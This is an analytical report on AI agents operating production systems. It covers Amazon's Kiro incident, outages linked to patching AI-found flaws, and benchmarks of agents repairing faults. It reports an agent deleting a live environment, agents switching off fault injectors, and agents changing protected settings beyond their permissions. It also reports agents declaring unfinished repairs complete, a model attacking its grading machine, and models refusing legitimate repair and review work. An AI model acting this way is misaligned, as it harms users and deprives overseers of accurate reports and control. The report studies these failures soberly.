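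| Recovery | Service restored after 13 hours | Duration unknown, 120,000 orders lost | Data restored with help from AWS |
| Speed | Unknown | A person carried out the change | Unknown, but deletion had begun before Grigorev noticed |

The Amazon tool in the second column only gave advice, which is the lowest degree of freedom. Restricting its permissions would not have helped, because the engineer already had the access needed to act on the advice.

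### "User error, not AI error"

Amazon is right that a person with the same permissions could have deleted the environment, and that narrower permissions would have prevented Kiro from deleting it. Some outside engineers also saw the access as the main problem. Kyler Middleton, an engineer at the healthcare technology company Veradigm, told TechTarget that "AI or not", nobody should have that much access to production without peer review.

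The excessive permissions made the deletion possible, but they also allowed many harmless actions, and by the Financial Times's account, Kiro chose to delete. The outage required both the permissions and the bad choice, so preventing either would have prevented it. Cook's objection to looking for a single root cause applies here. In its statement, Amazon explains which control should have stopped the deletion, while its critics mostly ask why the agent chose to delete.

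The Decoder argues that Amazon's explanation fits poorly with the fact that it added safeguards only afterwards, but this objection is weak because peer review is a standard remedy for human error too. The senior employee's remark that the outages were foreseeable is more damaging to Amazon's explanation. If colleagues could see that an unsupervised agent would eventually break something, then letting it work unsupervised was part of the error, and managers may share responsibility for that. Amazon had set a goal for 80 per cent of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week, and it tracked their progress. Quinn accuses the company of pushing its engineers to use the tools and then blaming the engineers when the tools cause trouble.

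Speed is one of several reasons such a mistake might be more likely or more harmful with an agent than with a person. A person can delete an environment quickly once they have decided to, so an agent would probably save more time before that, when a person might look up the procedure or ask a colleague and so have a chance to reconsider. Nobody has shown that this mattered in December. None of the published accounts includes how long Kiro took to decide or to delete, and the 13 hours is the length of the interruption.

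There is slightly better evidence that the agent failed to hesitate. Most engineers would probably want a second opinion before deleting a system that customers were using, but Kiro reportedly selected deletion as the best option. Still, this is one case, and if the engineer approved the plan, a person failed to hesitate too. People also take drastic steps under pressure, as Knight's engineers did when they removed the working code.

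The evidence is strongest for missing local knowledge. Amazon says its AI tool relied on an outdated wiki, and Grigorev's agent worked from a setup that misrepresented which system was live. David Loker, a vice president at CodeRabbit, which sells AI code-review tools, told Nolan about an AI assistant that wrote code based on false assumptions about the company's systems. The code looked valid and might have passed a quick review, but it would have crashed the production database. Loker expects such errors to be more common at large companies, where much of the code is old and poorly documented.

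People can lack local knowledge too. A new employee could have followed the same wiki page, and the same setup could have misled someone using Grigorev's laptop without an agent. But an engineer who reads the page directly might notice that it is old or mentions a system that no longer exists. An assistant's answer can leave out these reasons to doubt the information.

Using an agent can also lead people to check less. Grigorev said this happened to him, and an anonymous Amazon engineer told Nolan that some colleagues had become so reliant on AI that they "stop reviewing the code altogether". TechTarget cites a survey of 1,100 developers by SonarSource, which sells a code-checking tool, in which 96 per cent did not trust AI-generated code to work correctly but only 48 per cent always checked it before adding it to a project. If agents do lead people to check less, Amazon's distinction between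 user error and AI error becomes much less useful, because using AI would itself make user error more likely.

### How such incidents become public

The Kiro outage became public two months later, because employees talked to a newspaper. Amazon had written an internal review but did not publish it, and said no customers had asked about the interruption. Shoppers noticed the retail outages at once, but the possible role of AI emerged through leaked documents. Grigorev's case is known because he wrote about it. Near misses such as Loker's usually stay inside the company because nothing breaks.

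It is hard to tell which way this distorts the record. Companies that sell AI tools have reason to keep quiet about the damage those tools cause. But an outage of a cost-reporting service in one region would hardly have interested the international press if no AI had been involved.

Public databases of AI incidents add errors of their own. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that uses AI to write its entries. The OECD's *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* describes Kiro's changes as "unauthorized", although the newspaper's sources said that engineers had allowed Kiro to make changes. It also counts at least two outages at AWS, but Amazon says the second happened elsewhere in the company. The OECD's *AI-Assisted Code Changes Cause Major Outages at Amazon* (2026) attributes outages in both the shop and AWS to AI-assisted code.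 Amazon says that the March incidents did not involve AWS, and it acknowledges a role for AI in only one of them.

The AI Incident Database, another collection, includes a blog post among its reports on Kiro, *How an AI Bot Named Kiro Took Down AWS Cost Explorer* (2026). The blogger calls Kiro an internal AWS tool, although Amazon sells it, and presents as fact that Kiro acted without asking for permission. Such entries rely on the same newspaper investigation, so treating them as separate evidence would count that investigation several times.

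### Why the cases do not give a failure rate

Calculating a failure rate requires both a complete list of incidents and the number of changes that agents made to production, including those that caused no trouble. Two outages would be a terrible record over a hundred changes but an excellent one over a million. Amazon has not published how many production changes Kiro or Q has made.

A fair comparison between agents and people would also need changes of similar difficulty and risk. Engineers may give agents mostly routine work, which would make the agents look safer than they are, or turn to agents when stuck on a problem, which would make them look less safe. The size of the failures matters too, because an agent that fails half as often as a person could still do more harm if its failures delete whole environments.

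CodeRabbit examined 470 proposed changes to open-source software and found about 1.7 times as many problems in those written by AI as in those written by people. The firm has a commercial interest in code review. Its comparison covers code that someone could still correct before using it, so it does not measure how often an agent with access to live systems breaks something.

Amazon's statement that it had seen no evidence of more frequent mistakes with AI tools is hard to interpret, because the company may have compared thousands of changes and found no difference, or it may never have made the comparison. Amazon could settle the question for its own systems by publishing how many production changes its agents and its engineers each made, and how many of each group's changes caused an outage.

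## Outages from patching flaws that AI found, autumn 2026

Kiro reportedly deleted a live system itself, but in autumn 2026 AI models may have contributed to outages without touching one. Researchers used the models to search software for security flaws, and the models found flaws faster than organisations could test the patches that fix them. As far as is publicly known, people then decided which patches to install and when. Several US officials blame hurried patches for outages at the bank JPMorgan Chase and the National Security Agency (NSA) in mid-November, though neither organisation has publicly confirmed this.

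### Two old flaws in PHP

About 70 per cent of the world's websites run on the programming language PHP. In August 2026 Ryan Austin, a researcher at the Californian security firm Calif, used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to find two flaws in the software that runs PHP programs. Mint's *Explained* (2026) describes both as memory errors. If a request ran out of memory at the wrong moment, or ended in a fatal error, PHP could leave behind half-prepared data or a reference to memory it had already released. An attacker could exploit this to run commands on the server without a password. Wiz Research, a security firm owned by Google, found the same flaws independently a few weeks later, also with AI.

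A PHP developer raised concerns about out-of-memory errors in 2024. Nobody had a working attack then, and the repair was delayed because it was hard to make without breaking existing websites. The AI models later helped show that attackers could exploit the weakness, which made the repair urgent.

Details leaked on 20 October, a day before the patch came out. The NSA told organisations to patch at once or disconnect, according to The Straits Times' *Websites go dark worldwide as AI uncovers flaws in code* (2026). Many disconnected. The Dutch and Finnish governments took sites offline, and Germany took down several federal websites in what its digital ministry called a "purely preventive" move, TechRadar's *PHP security crisis live* (2026) reports. Users still lost access to these sites, but the operators had planned the outages and could end them when they were ready.

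### Thousands of repairs at once

PHP was one of many pieces of software being patched. Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 flaws in November, nearly 20 times as many as in November 2025, according to figures from the security firm Qualys cited in *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages* (Vicens and Anand, 2026).

Banks had been under pressure since April, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the head of the Federal Reserve summoned their chief executives to discuss Mythos, a new model from Anthropic. Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026) reports that the two officials wanted the banks to prepare for attacks by such models. By October, Bank of America had 3,000 employees patching flaws that Mythos had exposed and had hired 1,000 contractors to help, according to a CNBC report cited in Forlini's *'A failure of implementation'*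 (2026).

Even a small risk per patch adds up at this volume. Suppose each hurried patch has a 1 per cent chance of causing an outage, independently of the others. A company that installs 12 in a year has about an 11 per cent chance of at least one outage. If it installs 100, the chance is about 63 per cent.

### JPMorgan Chase and the NSA

On Monday 16 November, customers of several large US banks had trouble with payments and online accounts. JPMorgan Chase blamed a "software bug in on-premise hardware systems" (machines it runs itself) and said transactions were posting normally by about 6:30 p.m. Eastern time. The institutions' own accounts differed from the news stories, which often described a series of bank outages. The table draws on IBTimes UK's *US Bank Outages*, Outlook India's *JPMorgan Chase Outage* and Hürriyet Daily News' *Chase, United restore services after technical outages*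 (2026).

| Institution | Its own account |
|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | A bug in its internal systems, "not a systemic issue" |
| Bank of America and Wells Fargo | Their own systems were running normally or had no direct problem |
| U.S. Bank | No direct effect, but possible delays to payments through the transfer service Zelle that involved other banks |
| PNC | No direct impact, and delays from outside were easing |
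| Capital One | Services were normal, despite some customers' complaints |
| Zelle | Its network was working |

A Chase spokesman said other banks might have noticed slow transactions only when dealing with Chase, according to Boston 25 News' *What to know about the online banking delays affecting major US banks*. If so, the only outage was at Chase. Bank of America's 4,000 people are evidence of how much patching banks were doing, but not of what went wrong at JPMorgan.

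The next day, the NSA's internal network for classified information went down. The agency said it had suffered "temporary degradation during scheduled routine maintenance" (Los Angeles Times, *Classified communications network at the National Security Agency goes down*, 2026) and gave no further cause.

A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner, vice-chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, told Forlini that botched patches were linked to both the NSA outage and the "banking outages". Citing three people who knew of the private conversations, the Washington Sun reported that Wall Street executives and the NSA had told members of Congress the same thing (quoted in Slashdot's *Bank CEOs, NSA Tell Congress That AI-Driven Patches Are Behind Outages*, 2026). *Bessent Downplays Bank Outage Fears* (Phillips, 2026) covers an interview in which Bessent also linked JPMorgan's trouble to patching,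 and compared the work to a vaccine that makes your arm hurt the next day.

These accounts may not be independent. Warner said he had spoken to experts at JPMorgan, Apple and the NSA, according to WVTF's *Sen. Mark Warner doesn't believe rogue AI or a foreign actors are* (2026), and at least one person the Washington Sun quoted was a congressional official, so much of the reporting could come from the same few briefings. In his written statement, Warner was also more cautious than his spokesperson, calling his assessment preliminary and naming no affected system, according to IANS's *US Senator says recent outages show no sign of cyberattack so far*.

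The public and private accounts can both be true. A faulty patch is a software bug, and routine maintenance often includes installing patches. An FBI official cited by Outlook India traced JPMorgan's outage to a software release earlier that Monday. But a release can also add features or repair ordinary faults, and "scheduled routine maintenance" does not sound like an emergency. JPMorgan could clear up much of this by saying what the release was for and whether it went through the usual tests.

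The timing of the best-known flaws doesn't fit the outages well. Calif published a serious flaw in Java, a programming language common in large companies, on 17 November. Oracle released its patch that afternoon, a day after JPMorgan's outage. Calif had warned intelligence agencies beforehand, so the NSA might have started work on it early, but nobody has said it did. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, instead named a big PHP patch from "about 10 days ago" as the catalyst, according to Townhall's *Fox News' Laura Ingraham Couldn't Believe We Have No Cybersecurity Czar* (2026). The emergency PHP patch was 27 days old by then, so he may have meant a later patch or misremembered the date. A day later he told a House committee that nothing so far indicated the outages were related.

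Patching does not explain all of that week's outages either. WTVR's *Warner on recent tech outages* reports that Warner attributed the FAA's ground stop to work on fibre-optic lines, not patching. Microsoft blamed its outage on a defect that dated from July.

Vicens and Anand report that the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which regulates national banks, planned to examine JPMorgan's outage more closely, although its head, Jonathan Gould, had already called it "an isolated incident". Gould and three other regulators appeared before a House committee in early December. FedScoop's *Financial regulators defend cyber practices as AI attacks escalate* reports that they assured lawmakers their defences against intruders were sound, but it mentions no finding about the outage. Neither the bank nor its regulator appears to have published a detailed cause by then.

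### Why the repair is harder than the discovery

A researcher can often describe a flaw from one piece of code, but predicting the effects of fixing it requires knowing about everything that uses that code.

The Java flaw is in a decoder for Base64, a common way of writing binary data as text. When a string ends with the wrong number of padding characters, the decoder miscalculates how much memory it needs and writes past the end. Sixty-four letter As followed by an equals sign are enough to trigger the flaw, according to Mediasat's *Security startup Calif finds critical Java flaw, Oracle patches it* (2026). Calif found it in about an hour with OpenAI's coding agent Codex and built a working attack in two more, spending less than $200 on AI and needing no access to any customer's systems.

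A company installing the patch has a much larger job. Java programs use the decoder for logins, file uploads and network traffic. The US cybersecurity agency CISA warned that some copies of Java come inside other products and may not appear in a company's inventory, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Java4Shell Vulnerability Allows Remote Attacks on Major Java Apps*. Each supplier releases its repaired version on its own schedule. An old program may also depend on undocumented behaviour. Suppose a payroll system sends login data in a slightly wrong format that earlier versions accepted. If the new version rejects it, employees can't log in, even though the patch is correct.

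One of Calif's temporary workarounds is a setting that stops Java from using certain processor instructions. It protects machines with the affected Intel and AMD chips, but it prevents Java from starting on machines with ARM processors, which never had the flaw. A company that hurriedly applied the setting everywhere would disable its ARM servers the next time they restarted. To avoid this, someone has to know which processors the company uses, and that information isn't in the decoder's code.

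Amit Shah, whose company InstaLILY sells AI software, told Forlini that the AI may lack information about what else breaks when someone fixes a flaw, and that the person approving the patch sees a recommendation but not the systems the patch affects. This weakens approval as a safeguard. Amazon had the same problem in March, when an engineer acted on bad advice from an AI tool, but with these patches the advice may be accurate and still incomplete.

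Warner says that dozens of patches may go in together. Twenty patches form 190 pairs, so testing each patch alone leaves many interactions untested. If the system then fails, engineers have twenty possible causes to check. Rolling back all twenty may restore service, but it also reopens every flaw they closed, which attackers may by then know about.

### The cost of waiting

Attackers may exploit a flaw while website owners are still testing the patch. Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit the PHP flaws on one of its decoy machines on 17 October, four days before the patch existed. *AI Found Catastrophic Vulnerabilities in PHP, Running on 70% of All Websites* (Richter, 2026) quotes figures from the head of Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites. Cloudflare saw thousands of attempts in the ten hours before the announcement, tens of thousands in the 45 minutes after it, and eventually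 millions. Keeping a website online during a week of testing that patch would have been a serious risk.

Companies had more time to patch the Java flaw because an attacker had to design a separate attack for each application. Nobody had reported a real attack by 18 November. A company with an accurate list of its machines could have used a workaround for a few days while it tested the patch.

Most flaws are less urgent still. About 100,000 became public in 2026 up to mid-November, and attackers are known to have used 1,363 of them, according to Josh Bressers of the security firm VulnCheck. That is roughly 1.4 per cent, though some attacks go unnoticed and quick patching may have prevented others. Companies could rush the repairs that matter and test the rest properly only if they could tell in advance which flaws attackers would use. PHP's developers had to make this judgement in 2024 without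 a working attack to guide them, and the delay looked reasonable at the time.

### Did AI contribute?

David Woods, who prepared the SNAFUcatchers' report, thinks organisations are pushing complex systems to run faster and cheaper while removing what used to catch mistakes. "We're cutting out the cross checks, we're cutting out the tests," he told Walker (2026), in *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once*. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance, a non-profit, similarly told Forlini that staff don't always have time to test every update fully. However, Woods does not identify a check that JPMorgan or the NSA left out, so missing checks could explain their outages, but he hasn't shown that they do.

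Liz Fong-Jones, an engineer at the monitoring company Honeycomb, disagrees that AI is to blame. She regards the outages as cascading failures, "a decades-old phenomenon" that has nothing to do with writing or releasing code with AI. Her description fits Microsoft's outage very well. It fits JPMorgan's less well, because the bank has described a bug and slow transactions but not a cascade. She also doesn't address Warner's proposed explanation, in which people write and release the patch but AI makes them hurry. A hurried patch could start a cascade, just as a broken cable could.

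T.J. Marlin, who runs Guardrail Technologies, called it "statistically improbable" that so many failures were pure coincidence in the Los Angeles Times article *‘It’s not fine’* (2026), and suspected a shared supplier, update or dependency. Herbert Lin of Stanford thought a common agent was very unlikely but could not rule it out.

Downdetector's figures, which Walker reports, give limited support to either side. The website received nearly 6 million problem reports from US users in the seven days to 16 November, the highest weekly total in a year. Yet it counted only three major outages in the past 30 days, compared with a typical five. The weekly total was high partly because the services that failed were large. Microsoft's e-mail service alone has 450 million users (Deutscher, 2026, *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues*). Publicity may also have increased the number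 of reports, since a brief failure at United Airlines that affected fewer than 150 flights would hardly have made national news in a quieter week.

The count of major outages is more relevant to patching, because those 30 days cover nearly the whole period after the PHP patch. If hurried repairs had caused many more large outages, the count should have been well above five. But the numbers are small, and if major outages occur independently at an average of five a month, about one month in four will have three or fewer by chance. Downdetector also relies on complaints from the public, so it would miss the failure of a classified network. Its figures are evidence against a sharp rise in large public outages, but they cannot rule out a modest one, and they do not show what caused any single failure.

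The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, accepts that patches caused the bank and NSA outages. Unlike AI's critics, it argues that AI may have prevented something worse, because attackers with similar tools would eventually have found the same flaws. The attacks on PHP support this argument, but nobody can count the attacks that patches prevented, and the benefit of finding a flaw does not justify every untested repair. Cato also fears that blaming AI will lead to heavy regulation. Warner largely agrees with Cato about AI's benefit, since he expects systems to be safer in the end, but he disagrees about regulation. He says federal rules could have allowed officials to warn the public before the outages.

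Steinhauer expects discoveries and patches to rise to a peak and then decline as companies fix the underlying problems, and he compares the outages to closing a cracked bridge for repairs. The decline depends on companies removing old flaws faster than new code and better models lead to new discoveries. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, doubts this will happen and told the Washington Sun that more advanced models will keep finding vulnerabilities. It is too early to tell who is right. If the peak passes soon, extra staff and contractors may be enough. Otherwise, companies will have to test repairs about as fast as AI finds flaws, and many will probably want AI agents to do that work too.

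## Experiments that test AI agents as operators

The incidents so far don't show how often AI agents fail, but researchers can measure this by repeatedly breaking a test system and asking an agent to repair it. In tests from 2026, the best agents repaired more than half of the failures when handling one incident at a time. In a test with about six faults active at once, each lasting only minutes, agents repaired almost none.

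### How a test works

Site reliability engineering (SRE) is the work of keeping production systems running. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) gives agents 90 SRE exercises. Each starts with a working application, such as a small social network or a hotel-booking site, running on a cluster of computers that share the load. Kubernetes, a widely used program, decides which computer runs which part of the application and restarts parts that stop. Another program imitates users by sending a steady flow of requests.

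The test then injects a fault, such as changing the port number of one service so that other services can no longer reach it. The agent can read logs, measurements and traces of each request's path through the application. It can also run the commands that engineers use to inspect and change a Kubernetes cluster. It has 30 minutes to submit a written diagnosis and carry out a repair.

To check the repair, a program tests whether the fault is gone and the system is healthy again, including whether users' requests succeed. A language model grades the diagnosis on nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether it names the component where the fault began. The diagnosis needs at least seven yeses to pass. The grader agreed with a human expert on 95 of 100 sampled diagnoses.

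Test results depend heavily on how repairs are checked. In ITBench, an older test, a simple loop that kept restarting programs could pass 8 of 18 repair problems, because restarting cleared the alert without fixing anything. Agents could also find the program that was injecting the faults and switch it off. SREGym hides that program and checks the system itself instead of the alerts.

### Failures with unfamiliar causes

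Clark and colleagues ran every exercise three times with each agent. They tested the coding agents Claude Code and Codex, and Stratus, an operations agent built partly by the same researchers. Stratus can undo a failed repair and try again. The table shows success rates without and with background noise, meaning brief, unrelated disturbances such as a program that crashes and recovers by itself.

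| Agent and model | Correct diagnosis | Successful repair | Both in the same run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.6% / 62.6% | 75.6% / 76.3% | 60.7% / 53.7% |
| Stratus, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.5% / 51.5% | 78.5% / 61.1% | 54.8% / 39.6% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 70.0% / 59.3% | 63.7% / 61.9% | 53.3% / 45.9% |
| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | 40.4% / 38.1% | 40.4% / 41.9% | 27.4% / 26.7% |

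Noise made every agent worse at diagnosis, because agents tended to settle on the first plausible cause they found. In one exercise, the real fault was a wrong database password. An agent repeatedly mentioned the command that sets the password, but still blamed a memory shortage.

The kind of failure made a larger difference. Most of the 90 exercises resemble those in older tests, typically with a single fault in one application. Thirteen are new and include hardware failures and failures with several interacting causes. Without noise, Stratus with Sonnet 4.6 fully solved 64 per cent of the exercises taken from older tests but only 18 per cent of the new ones. The rates were 61 and 28 per cent for Claude Code, and 58 and 15 per cent for Codex. Clark and colleagues describe the differences as up to 40 per cent, though these figures imply gaps of 33 to 46 percentage points. The exact size of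 the gaps is uncertain because each rate for the new exercises comes from only 39 runs. Claude Code's rate on the new exercises was higher with noise, at 49 per cent, probably by chance.

One of the new exercises makes a disk return occasional errors when programs read from it. In nine runs without noise, no agent suspected the disk. The agents blamed the application for handling errors badly, or its users for sending too many requests. An engineer would normally check the disk's own error records, but no agent suggested this.

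Other exercises recreate failures that continue after their trigger is gone, like the collapse of Amazon's lease manager in October 2025. In one, the hotel-booking site gives up on a connection after 50 milliseconds and retries up to 30 times. The test sends it 3,000 requests a second and briefly slows the processors. So many requests fail and repeat that the site stays overloaded after the processors recover. In these exercises, agents usually found the bad setting, but none connected it with the limit on computing capacity that made it dangerous. They still repaired some failures by correcting the setting and restarting the affected services.

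Across all exercises, agents that had diagnosed the fault wrongly still repaired it in 22 to 62 per cent of cases, depending on the agent and the noise. Some corrected themselves when the trouble continued, while others applied a familiar remedy that happened to work. Engineers also try familiar remedies before they know the cause, but this is risky in a large system. Restarts helped at Amazon in 2025 but at first failed at Microsoft in 2026, and an agent that does not know the cause cannot tell whether a restart will help. When agents diagnosed the fault correctly, they still failed to repair it in 11 to 32 per cent of runs.

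### Sixty faults in an hour

*SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on three demonstration applications with 11 to 41 services, in the conditions an engineer on duty faces. Alerts come in a stream, and new faults arrive while old ones are still active. Agents in SREGym, by contrast, have only one incident to deal with and don't have to detect that something is wrong.

Each run injects about 60 faults over an hour, at a rate that quadruples by the end, and then continues for half an hour without new ones. On average, about six faults are active at once. Some of the faults are code changes that look reasonable and pass the service's own tests, as Microsoft's July fix presumably did. The test removes each fault after four to twelve minutes, whether or not the agent has repaired it. Every two minutes, it starts the agent for up to 110 seconds and gives it the full list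 of alerts and any notes the agent saved earlier.

For each fault, the agent can earn credit for grouping the right alerts into an incident, for locating the cause, and for repairing it before the test removes it. The score is

100 × (1 − d/2) × the average over all faults of (a + ab + abc)/3

where a, b and c equal 1 if the agent grouped, located and repaired the fault, and 0 if it did not. Multiplying them means that a repair earns nothing unless the agent also grouped and located the fault. The value of d is 1 if the agent attempted a forbidden action during the run, such as reading protected passwords, which halves the score. No agent did.

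Suppose a run has four faults. The agent completes every stage for one, including the repair. It groups the alerts for another but names the wrong cause, and it fails to group the alerts for the other two. Its score is 100 × (1 + 1/3)/4, or 33.3. An agent that grouped the alerts for every fault and located them all but repaired none would score 66.7, so a middling score does not necessarily mean that the agent repaired anything.

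A method called Keep-agent, using the model Kimi K2.5, had the best score, 41.3. It grouped 77.5 per cent of the faults, located 49.1 per cent and repaired 1.7 per cent. Keep-agent does most of the grouping with fixed rules and calls the language model only once per round, to propose causes and repairs. The second-best of the ten methods, at 33.5, was a script that used no language model and matched each type of alert to a fixed action, such as restarting a program or rolling back a service. Codex and Claude Code scored between 8 and 20.

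Tian and colleagues conclude that agents often group and locate faults but almost never repair them in time. Their figures support the claim about repairs, since no method repaired more than 2.4 per cent of faults. But agents located faults less often than the conclusion suggests. Thirteen of the 19 combinations of method and model located fewer than 15 per cent of the faults, though the strict scoring gave no credit for a correct cause described in unexpected words.

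### One fault, from alert to outcome

In one SRE-Marathon fault, the settings for a Kubernetes service contain the wrong image tag. Kubernetes runs each service from an image, a packaged copy of the program, and the tag specifies which version to use. With the wrong tag, Kubernetes cannot start a new copy of the service. A complete repair requires rolling back the settings.

On a demonstration shop called Online Boutique, the test injected a wrong image tag into the checkout service at minute 62, while four other faults were active. Keep-agent was not told about the new fault. It had to notice it from alerts, such as those for failing requests or programs that could not start, in a list that also covered the other four faults. Keep-agent grouped the relevant alerts, identified the checkout service and its image as the source, and rolled the service back at minute 65. The service was healthy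 again by minute 70 and stayed healthy until the test removed the fault at minute 72. In the test's main runs, Keep-agent completed all the stages for only three faults, and no other method completed them for any fault.

Claude Code faced the same type of fault in another shop and also identified the right service. But it first made two configuration changes that did not help and attempted a third that the test's safety rules blocked. It rolled the service back at minute 52, but the test removed the fault at minute 54, before the rollback could take effect.

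Agents often applied the wrong remedy to the right service. ReAct, a simple agent that alternates between reasoning and using tools, made 46 changes when running on the Kimi K2.5 model, and 44 of them targeted faults it never repaired. As the number of faults grew, it wrote about nine times as many incident reports per round but made few changes. Another agent, ORBIT, grouped 77 per cent of the faults but never attempted a repair.

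The time limit also explains part of the result. Google's engineers took 25 minutes to find the cause of the login outage in December 2020, so they would also have scored no repairs under this limit, although their system was far larger. When Tian and colleagues gave ReAct only five faults and left each in place until the end of the run, it repaired half of them, compared with 0.6 per cent in the main test. With ten faults it repaired 18 per cent. These runs differed in several ways, so they do not separate the effect of fewer faults from the effect of more time. No human team took the test, so the scores cannot show whether people would have done better.

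Agents can also make matters worse for users. Tian and colleagues compared the number of failed or slow requests in each agent's runs with the number in a run where nobody intervened. When the agents ran on Kimi K2.5, five of the nine left users worse off than no intervention, in one case with 50 per cent more affected requests. When they ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, the same five left users better off. Some of this variation must be chance, because ORBIT's runs had up to 7 per cent fewer affected requests than the comparison run even though it changed nothing. Another agent's runs had 24 per cent more, although it made only five changes in total.

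Tian and colleagues used only these two models, which they chose for their low cost, and acknowledge that more capable ones were available. SREGym's main results also come from older models. Newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, would probably score higher on both tests.

### Checking that a repair is safe

*Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models from five companies, and those two newer models did best. Its 20 tasks involve three applications: an online shop, a business-management system and a chat service modelled on Slack. The agent has an hour and narrow permissions. To succeed, it must restore the service while traffic continues, and its repair must pass a safety check. The check restarts the affected service or repeats the fault's trigger to see whether the repair lasts. It also verifies that protected data is intact and that the agent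 changed only what the task allowed.

The table lists the five best models. Fu and colleagues ran each model 15 times on each task, at different levels of reasoning effort. The last column shows an estimate of how often a model would pass the same task five times in a row.

| Model | Runs passed | Five passes in a row |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 59.0% | 33% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.0% | 27% |
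| Claude Fable 5.1 | 44.0% | 18% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 39.3% | 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37.3% | 14% |

The other five models passed between 26 and 36 per cent. The ranking at the top is uncertain because there were so few tasks, and the margin of error for GPT-6 Astra runs from 43 to 74 per cent. The paper also gives three different figures for the best single setting, between 60 and 65 per cent. More reasoning helped little. Among the eight models with the same five effort settings, the pass rate rose from 39 per cent at the lowest setting to 44 per cent at the highest, which could be chance, while the cost more than doubled.

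Models differed sharply on individual tasks. GPT-6 Astra failed all 15 runs of a task that Claude Opus 5.5 passed 13 times, and passed 14 runs of another that Opus 5.5 passed only 4 times. The paper's figures for single tasks do not all agree, but a difference this large suggests that each model has persistent weaknesses on particular tasks. Running more copies of one model would do little about these weaknesses, but adding a second model from another company might help.

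The service recovered in 2,129 of the 3,000 runs, or 71 per cent, but 990 of those repairs failed the safety check. Only 38 per cent of all runs both restored the service and passed the check. Many older tests would have counted all 2,129 as successes.

Some of the unsafe repairs worked when the agent finished, but the service failed again after a restart or when the trigger returned. In 448 failed runs, the agent changed something that was not on the permitted list, most often in a part of the system unrelated to the fault. In 51 of these, it altered protected database settings. In 145 other runs, the agent made the right repair but then moved a scheduled maintenance job to a time that was still unsafe. In 38 more, it corrected the number of database connections but then raised it above the allowed maximum. The agents could not see the checks, so, like an engineer new to a company, they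 may not have known about every limit they broke.

Agents also often stopped too early. They made the complete repair in 1,638 runs but still failed 672 of them. In about half of those failures, the service had not yet recovered when the agent declared the job finished. A queue might still have been draining, or the fault might have left duplicate records behind. On tasks with several faults, agents made only part of the repair in 595 runs, and in 549 of those they declared it complete. During Amazon's October 2025 outage, an operator that made this mistake might have stopped at 2:25 a.m., when the database's address worked again but most of the outage was still to come.

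### Refusals and shortcuts

Some models refused tasks because their developers had added safeguards against hacking, and repairing a system can resemble breaking into one. Retrying usually worked, and Fu and colleagues counted a task as failed if the model still refused after three retries. Their failure categories do not list refusals separately, so the effect on the scores is unclear. The safeguards can be sensitive. When the researchers asked Claude Opus 5.5 to review records of the 3,000 runs for signs of cheating, it refused to review 696, while GPT-6 Astra refused 11. A refusal that disappears on a retry causes little delay, but a persistent one would do the most harm when a company is fixing a security flaw while under attack, because the work then looks most like hacking.

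In an earlier version of the tasks, Claude Opus 5 attacked the machine that graded it by sending a disguised program, which the machine ran automatically. Fu and colleagues blame their own set-up, which left out information the agent needed to submit its work. But real systems have many such gaps, and an agent that operates production systems could do more damage than one that attacks a grading machine.

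How often agents attempted shortcuts in the final version is unknown. Four models judged the same 2,272 runs. Claude Opus 5 flagged the smallest share, 15 per cent, and GPT-6 Astra flagged the largest, 68 per cent. Many of the flagged runs involved behaviour that did not affect the result, such as looking for the solution files.

### Comparisons with people and with real incidents

None of the three main tests includes human engineers, so the clearest comparison with people comes from DBA-Bench, a 2026 test of 106 tasks on the database PostgreSQL. Fu and colleagues report that human database administrators made safe repairs in 93.4 per cent of the tasks, while the best automated method did so in 17.9 per cent. They do not say how much time each side had or how well the administrators knew the databases, but minor differences in conditions could not explain such a large gap.

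The gap may be smaller with newer models. In *DiagDBench* (2026), a later test of database repair, the best agent used GPT-6 Astra and scored 56.24 out of 100, though the tasks and scoring differ from those of the earlier test. The same model scored 52.44 inside Codex, so the program around a model also affects the result. Two older methods that wrote a diagnostic report and then turned it into commands scored only about 20. One reason may be that they could not adjust a repair after seeing its effect.

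ORCA-bench, another 2026 test, covers only diagnosis. Fu and colleagues report that it gives agents recorded data from 884 incidents and from 195 cases in which nothing is wrong. The weakest model invented an implausible cause in 40 per cent of its reports. The fault-free cases, which Fu and colleagues' own test lacks, are valuable because an operator that repairs a healthy system can cause an outage, as Amazon's health checks did when they removed working machines.

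*Where LLM Agents Get Stuck Debugging Databases* (2026) follows an agent through eight real incidents in ten days on a live system. The agent eventually found the right answer every time, but often only after announcing a cause, releasing a fix and withdrawing it. The team released two to four changes to production on every day with an incident. Five incidents depended on the timing of programs running at once, like the race condition at Amazon, and the agent's first attempt was wrong in all five. A test that records only the final result would have counted these as successes, although each wrong fix was another change to a system people were using. Eight incidents in one company are too few to generalise from.

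*InfraBench* (2026) tested 18 agent configurations on infrastructure tasks and checked the systems again later, for example after a restart. Much as in Incident-Arena, agents often got a system working again without dealing with what it would need later.

### How scores relate to availability

Operators usually measure reliability as availability, the share of time a service works. A target of 99.9 per cent allows about 8.8 hours of downtime a year, and a target of 99.99 per cent allows about 53 minutes. The Microsoft outage of November 2026 lasted 23 hours and 50 minutes, nearly three years' allowance at the lower target.

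These targets depend on how long failures last, while most of the tests count how many an agent repairs. For example, suppose a service has 24 incidents a year and engineers end each one in 20 minutes. Yearly downtime is 8 hours, just within the 99.9 per cent target. The company then lets an agent try first. It ends 60 per cent of incidents in 5 minutes. It gives up on the rest after 5 minutes and hands them over to the engineers, who take their usual 20. An incident now lasts 13 minutes on average (0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 25), and yearly downtime falls to 5.2 hours.

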